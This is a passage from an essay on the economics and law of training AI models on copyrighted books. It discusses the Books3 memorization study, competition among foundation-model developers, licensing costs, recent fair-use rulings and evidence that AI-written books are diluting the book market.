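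Developers may well have had such sources. The Authors Guild alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI took an undisclosed dataset called Books2 from a pirate repository. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tested OpenAI's models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, the publisher that O'Reilly founded. GPT-4o scored 82 percent at recognizing text from behind the publisher's paywall, where chance is 50 percent, but the result does not show how the text reached the model. Authors and publishers also alleged that Anthropic had used Books3, LibGen and a third collection, according to the notes for *Should AI Read Without Permission*, a podcast episode about Jia and Nagaraj's study. If other libraries explain part of the effect, it is still an effect of pirated books, but it is weaker evidence that a developer used Books3 in particular.

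Training on LibGen could also make the measured effect of Books3 too small. Every book in the test came from LibGen, so a developer that used LibGen may have trained on the books in both groups, and being in Books3 would then make little difference. This might explain why Claude, Gemini and Llama 70B scored higher than OpenAI's models overall but showed smaller effects in the main estimates.

The amount of web text about a book is a more serious problem, because it has nothing to do with piracy. Chang and colleagues searched Google for passages from each book and found that GPT-4's accuracy rose with the number of results. The correlation was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. Books from the 2010s appeared when many readers were already discussing books online. Books from 2022 or 2023 are too recent to be in Books3, but they may also have appeared too late for some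 models' training data, so their low scores could make Books3 look more important than it was. The names may also differ in how easy they are to guess, since nonfiction from the 2010s often mentions people and companies that were then in the news.

Jia and Nagaraj partly address this by adjusting for each book's ratings and reviews on Goodreads. The estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly changes, from 2.8 to 3.0 points, which makes it less likely that popularity alone explains the result. But activity on one website is only a rough measure of everything written about a book. A stronger check would be to run the same test on a model whose developer is known to have left copyrighted books out of its training data. If that model also did better on books from the years that Books3 covers well, the cause would have to be something other than pirated text.

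### Memorization and performance

The study's full title refers to the impact of pirated data on "LLM performance". In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the legal scholar Matthew Sag (2025) objects to the word "performance". He accepts that Books3 left a measurable trace in the models. But Chang and colleagues had used name cloze to detect memorization, and he sees no reason why the same test should count as a general measure of performance. People use language models to translate, draft, summarize and solve problems, and a model could be very good at remembering names from novels but bad at all of these. Sag grants that models tend to be more useful when they predict text more accurately, but he considers the connection loose. The instrumental variable does not address this objection, since it can only improve the estimate of an effect on recall.

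Jia and Nagaraj acknowledge much of this. They call name cloze a narrow test and want to add tasks such as summarizing a book. They also write that their evidence on training data is indirect, that they did not measure book sales, and that their results do not settle whether the copying was fair use. But they also write that they can refute the claim that any single source has a negligible effect on model performance. Sag's objection is right here, because the results are evidence only against the narrower claim that a single source has a negligible effect on what a model remembers from that source.

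The study compares different books within the same model, so it cannot show whether training on Books3 made GPT-4o a better writer in general. Any such improvement would help the model equally with books inside and outside the dataset, and the comparison would cancel it out. Asking a broader set of questions about each book would not solve this problem. Measuring the effect on general performance requires at least two models, one trained with the books and one without.

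Memorization can still be useful for questions about the memorized books. When Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to date a novel from a 250-word passage, it was wrong by an average of 0.6 years for the books it had memorized best and 14.5 years for those it had memorized least. It may simply have recognized the novel and recalled the date. The difference between the two groups was inconclusive when GPT-4 estimated how much time passes in a scene, a task that required more reasoning.

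Several groups have trained models with and without copyrighted material. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, 2025) studied websites that ask AI companies' crawlers not to collect their pages. Removing these sites cut the training text by 8 percent. Models trained with and without them did about equally well on ten tests of general knowledge, averaging 42.5 and 42.8 percent. Also removing 1,158 news publishers made almost no difference, probably because other sites had republished the same facts.

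Fan and colleagues did find losses in specialized fields. When they added the excluded medical pages late in training, accuracy on a test of biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0 percent. Leaving out the restricted sites also reduced word-for-word memorization of New York Times articles and knowledge of the facts in them. This fits Jia and Nagaraj's finding that text matters most when there are few substitutes for it. But the experiment used web pages instead of books, and its models had only 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), compared with 70 billion in the larger Llama. The effects may differ in larger models.

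de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, tested books directly. With the consent of Norwegian rights holders, they trained models of 7 billion parameters with and without copyrighted books and newspapers and compared them on 28 tasks in Norwegian. Adding both kinds of material tended to improve the results, but adding fiction alone seemed to make them worse. The first comparison is not perfectly clean, because the larger dataset also contained more text in other languages. Books may also matter more in Norwegian than in English, which has far more text on the web.

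The most direct evidence on Books3 comes from *Stacked from One* (2026), a paper about helping models handle longer texts. Models whose additional training left out Books3 were worse at predicting the next words of other texts. The researchers suggest that professionally written books are better organized and contain fewer errors than most other training data. Predicting unfamiliar text is a broader ability than recalling a name from a particular book, so this is some evidence that Books3 improved models beyond memorization. But the test measured only prediction, and the size of any benefit for tasks such as translation or summarizing remains unknown.

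## Economic argument on AI competition, licensing and fair use

If books make language models better, the cost of getting them affects which companies can build a good model. Nagaraj first treated this as an issue of competition between AI companies, in his 2024 paper with Azoulay and Krieger, and later as a copyright issue.

### Who profits from an invention

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, ask whether a few firms will dominate the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build applications. They borrow their method from a 1986 article by the economist David Teece about why some inventors profit and others lose out to imitators. Teece asked whether rivals can copy the invention and who holds the complementary assets, meaning the things a firm needs besides the invention to profit from it. For example, Eli Lilly and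 Novo Nordisk still dominate the market for synthetic insulin through complementary assets, their brands and distribution, although the patents on its formulation expired more than two decades ago.

The paper's evidence on how easily rivals can copy leading AI developers is mixed. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and patents protect little of what came after. Developers can still hide their models' weights (the trained parameters) and the details of their training data, and some of their engineers' know-how is not written down. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that secrecy protects the leaders for now but is unlikely to keep rivals out for long.

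The paper's main example is Meta's Llama. In March 2023 somebody leaked its weights, a week after Meta had begun taking requests for access. Several improved versions appeared within a month. By the end of the year, startups and academic groups had based 30 percent of their new language models on Llama or its direct descendants. The paper calls the leak a natural experiment, but there is no comparison group, so it is hard to say how many of these developers would otherwise have used another open model.

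The complementary assets are harder to leak. The paper lists six:

- **Computing power for training.** Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail prices.
- **The capacity to serve users.** Answering millions of questions a day can cost more than training the model did.
- **Safety and governance procedures.** If regulators impose strict requirements, firms that already have such procedures gain an advantage. The EU's privacy law had a similar effect on web services, where concentration increased.
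- **Benchmarks.** Firms invest in the tests that people use to compare models.
- **Training data that are not public.**
- **Data network effects.** Users' corrections improve a model, and a better model attracts more users. Azoulay and colleagues are least sure of this one.

They predict that a few firms will control foundation models, while newcomers mostly build applications on top, much as developers build apps for phones. They see the best hope for a more open market in a "rogue" technology giant that gives its model away because it expects to gain in other ways, such as by attracting researchers or using outsiders' improvements. Meta was the obvious candidate, but they doubted that its commitment would last, and a free model does not provide the chips needed to train the next one.

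Azoulay and colleagues do not treat concentration as bad in itself, since firms in a very crowded market may earn too little to pay for risky research. They therefore make modest proposals, such as having public research funders negotiate for computing power on behalf of universities and startups.

In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of which the paper named among the leaders. This fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because a market can stay concentrated for other reasons, such as the leaders' skill. OpenAI and Anthropic, both young companies, raised about $14 billion in the first nine months of 2023, so a newcomer could acquire the complementary assets if investors were willing to pay for them.

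The prediction about openness was less accurate. Azoulay and colleagues were right to doubt that Meta would remain the main source of open models, but the supply of these models depended less on Meta than they had feared. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, now come from China and are some months behind the leading models. At a Berkeley panel in November 2025, transcribed in *Generative AI Is Terrific, But Is It Really Legal?* (Chayes, Samuelson and Nagaraj, 2026), the computer scientist Jennifer Chayes argued that this openness gives China a better chance of becoming the strongest contributor to generative AI.

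### The Copyright Office's roundtable

Azoulay and colleagues warn that if developers need licenses to train on copyrighted work, only those with enough money and legal expertise may be able to assemble good training data. They want the courts to rule soon, though they do not say which way, and suggest that the US solicitor general encourage the Supreme Court to take a case.

Nagaraj was one of ten economists whom the US Copyright Office invited to a roundtable on AI on 23 January 2024, after several months of discussion. The Office's chief economist edited the resulting volume, *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes, 2025), which lists Nagaraj as principal contributor to the chapter on developers' access to training data. But the contributors were summarizing the group's discussions, and the volume includes a disclaimer against attributing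 any particular idea to them. The Office takes no position on the ideas (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025).

The chapter mostly lists what economists would need to measure. One factor is how easily developers can replace one source with another. Newspapers can charge a high price for a licence only if a model trained on Reddit discussions handles current events much worse than one trained on newspapers. Another factor is how much users care about quality. A writer looking for ideas may be happy with output that a film studio would reject.

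Restrictions would also affect some developers more than others. An open-source project that publishes its training data is easy to sue, and it would need a licence that also lets others reuse the data. Startups have less money and less data of their own than large companies. Google, for example, has billions of emails in Gmail, and Adobe has a large library of stock images.

A separate chapter, whose principal contributors were Michael D. Smith and Rahul Telang, describes a drawback of letting developers take whatever is openly available. Publishers may respond by moving free articles behind paywalls, which would keep out human readers too. This could happen even if AI did not reduce publishers' sales, because a paywall makes it easier to charge developers.

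### Two markets

At the Berkeley panel on 10 November 2025, Nagaraj began with a dispute about how AI will affect economic growth. US growth has averaged about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity and computers. Some economists therefore regard AI as a "normal technology" that will help to keep growth on the same path, while computer scientists and AI's proponents talk of 10 percent. An economy doubles in about 35 years at 2 percent growth and in about seven at 10 percent. Nagaraj did not choose between the forecasts, but said that AI will transform the economy and that the disagreement is about how much.

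He found that these debates overlooked the economics of fair use and compensation. He distinguished two markets that unlicensed training might harm. The first is the market for training data. Disney, for example, has a well-developed licensing business, and a developer that uses its works without paying may deprive it of a fee even if people watch as many Disney films as before. The second is the market for the original creative works, which he calls the home market. Someone who asks a chatbot for the plot of a J.K. Rowling novel may no longer feel like reading it.

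He presented both as arguments that people make, without saying that either harm had occurred, and he expects the answers to differ between media and technologies. He offered some evidence on the home market from his work with Reimers, which found that Google's book scanning increased sales of printed books. He suggested that AI might also make people more interested in the originals.

Separating the markets is useful because counting lost licence fees as harm is partly circular. A rightsholder loses a licence fee only if the law entitles it to one, which is what the courts are being asked to decide. Lost book sales are a loss however the courts rule, and economists can try to measure them.

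### Why training data are hard to price

Nagaraj sees transaction costs, the costs of finding an owner and agreeing on terms, as the main obstacle to a market for training data. There are millions of copyright holders and no established way to negotiate with all of them. He also reported AI companies' argument that they would not know whom to pay even if they wanted to.

Suppose a book is worth $5 to a developer and its author would accept $2. Both would gain from a deal, but they won't make one if finding the author and drawing up a contract costs $50. If a publisher controls the rights to 10,000 such books, a single negotiation costing $20,000 adds only $2 per book, which leaves $1 of the $3 gain to share. This is why large rightsholders sign most of the known agreements.

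A book's retail price is a poor guide to setting a fee. It reflects what readers will pay to read the book, while a developer cares about how much high-quality text the book adds to the training data. Nagaraj said there is no reason to expect the two values to match. His study of Books3 with Jia suggests they may even be inversely related. Being in the dataset improved models' recall more for obscure books than for popular ones, though recall is only one of the things a developer might pay for.

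Nagaraj said he had talked with many academic authors who are glad for AI systems to use their work for free, because they write to be read rather than to earn royalties. Authors who earn a living from writing have different incentives, and he saw no consensus on how to value either kind of work.

An audience member asked about publishers that license their books only if the AI company guarantees citations. Nagaraj called citations helpful but "a band-aid on the deeper philosophical issues". A model's answer draws on millions of works in combination, and no output corresponds to a single source. He compared assigning credit for an answer to asking how much of his six-year-old daughter's success in a future exam should be credited to what she is reading now.

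This is a good argument against using citations to calculate payments for training. It is weaker when a chatbot searches the web and summarizes a particular article, because then the source is known. A citation may also send readers to the original, as Google's scans seem to have done.

### The case for payment and the case against

Pamela Samuelson, a legal scholar at Berkeley, summarized both sides at the panel. Many authors, artists and programmers say that AI systems write and draw well only because the work they learned from was good. They object that large companies copied that work without permission, credit or payment, in some cases from pirate sites, and now sell products that compete with it. Developers answer that they use books as data about how words relate to each other, which is a very different purpose from reading them. They also say that the outputs do not replace the originals,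 and that licensing at the necessary scale is impossible.

The last claim is too strong. The Copyright Office volume lists agreements between OpenAI and several news publishers, and one in which Stable Audio, a music generator, licensed more than 800,000 audio files from a single library. In a court brief, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and other creators' groups describe the licensing market for training data as established. But these deals mostly cover material that is hard to take from the open web and belongs to a few large owners. They provide little evidence about whether a developer could license millions of books from individual authors.

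Collective licensing might help. Music societies already sell blanket licences and divide the money among their members, although the owners of text are more scattered than those of music. The economists at the roundtable also considered that a work may be worth less to a developer than the lowest price its owner would accept. In that case it is efficient for them not to make a deal, and forcing one would make society poorer. Joshua Gans, another member of the roundtable, has modelled what happens when the two sides can't negotiate at all. He finds that a mechanism like fair use, applied after the event, can lead to better results than either full copyright protection or none.

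Developers also argue that licensing fees could limit competition. In September 2026 the United States (2026) told the court hearing the cases against OpenAI that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees. Azoulay and colleagues had raised the same possibility two years earlier. At the panel, Nagaraj added that a wider range of developers leads to cheaper models and faster progress. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the fees. A payment tied to a developer's revenue would burden a startup much less than a large upfront payment. The need for computing power may also keep out more startups than copyright does.

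### The first rulings

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training with books in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not, according to TalksOnLaw's *AI Models & Copyright Battles*. Anthropic had downloaded about 7 million pirated books and settled for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown harm to the market for their books, and he did not treat the piracy as decisive.

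According to Samuelson, both judges rejected the idea that authors are entitled to control a market for training data. That leaves the home market as the main point of dispute. The *Bartz* ruling also makes the retail price of a copy relevant to licensing, because a developer that can legally buy one copy and train on it has little reason to pay much more for permission.

The settlement is a poor guide to what the books were worth to Anthropic. Nagaraj said a company in this position considers how much it could lose in court, which is not determined by how useful the data is. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work that was registered in time. If all 7 million books had qualified, even the minimum would have exceeded $5 billion.

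In September 2026 the Third Circuit held that Ross Intelligence's use of Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, to train a legal search tool was not fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the copied material for a very similar purpose.

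In Nagaraj's terms, market harm is easy to establish in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, because Ross's product was aimed at the same market as the work it copied. Harm is harder to establish for a chatbot trained on novels, because many of its uses don't compete with any novel. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents rightsholders, draws a broader lesson from the case. He argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning should concern generative AI defendants in general.

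### Evidence of market dilution

The hardest question about the home market is market dilution, the argument that AI-generated works harm authors by competing with their books, even without copying them. Alsup dismissed it. Chhabria thought it could defeat a fair-use defence if authors brought evidence, but those suing Meta had not. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that copyright law does not recognize dilution as a harm. Nagaraj told the Berkeley audience that the argument was relatively new and the economic evidence for it "scant".

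He returned to the subject in August 2026 in a podcast for Charles River Associates (CRA), a consultancy that lists him as an academic affiliate. According to the summary of CRA's *Copyright in the age of AI* (2026), he explained why training, memorization, reproduction and market substitution are distinct and need separate evidence. A model can train on a novel without memorizing it, or memorize passages that no user asks for, and even a reproduced passage may not reduce the author's sales.

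By then there was more evidence on dilution. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They matched the books with daily sales data from a panel supplied by a large publisher. Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-written made up 20 percent of the sample but earned 11 percent of revenue in the period around their release. These books' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026. By these figures, AI-written books are no longer commercially irrelevant, at least in this part of the market.

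Whether they reduced other authors' income is less certain. The number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so average revenue per selling book fell by more than half. This comparison exaggerates the problem because books tend to sell best soon after release. The sample starts in January 2023, so every book in the first quarter was new, while many on sale in 2026 were years old.

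A fairer comparison in the same study covers only pre-orders and roughly the first 90 days of sales. Revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of eight. The exception was fantasy and horror, where it rose by 35 percent. AI-written books had arrived latest and in the smallest numbers in that genre. This pattern is consistent with dilution, but revenue per book rose in 2024 before it fell, and eight genres are too few to rule out other differences between them. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as associations and acknowledge that readers may have benefited from lower prices and more choice.

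A court would also need to know whether the flood of AI-written books resulted from the copying that authors are suing over. If models trained only on licensed and public-domain books could write romance novels that sell equally well, the same flood would have come without any infringement. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for a connection by counting rare phrases that also appear in a handful of earlier books. Such phrases covered 45 percent of the text in the 50 top-earning AI-written books, compared with 38 percent in the 50 top-earning books without AI text and 19 percent in prize-winning fiction. The difference between the two groups of bestsellers is real but modest, and human authors of genre fiction evidently reuse a lot of phrases too. A more direct test would compare sales of fiction written by a model trained on copyrighted novels with sales of fiction written by one trained without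 them.
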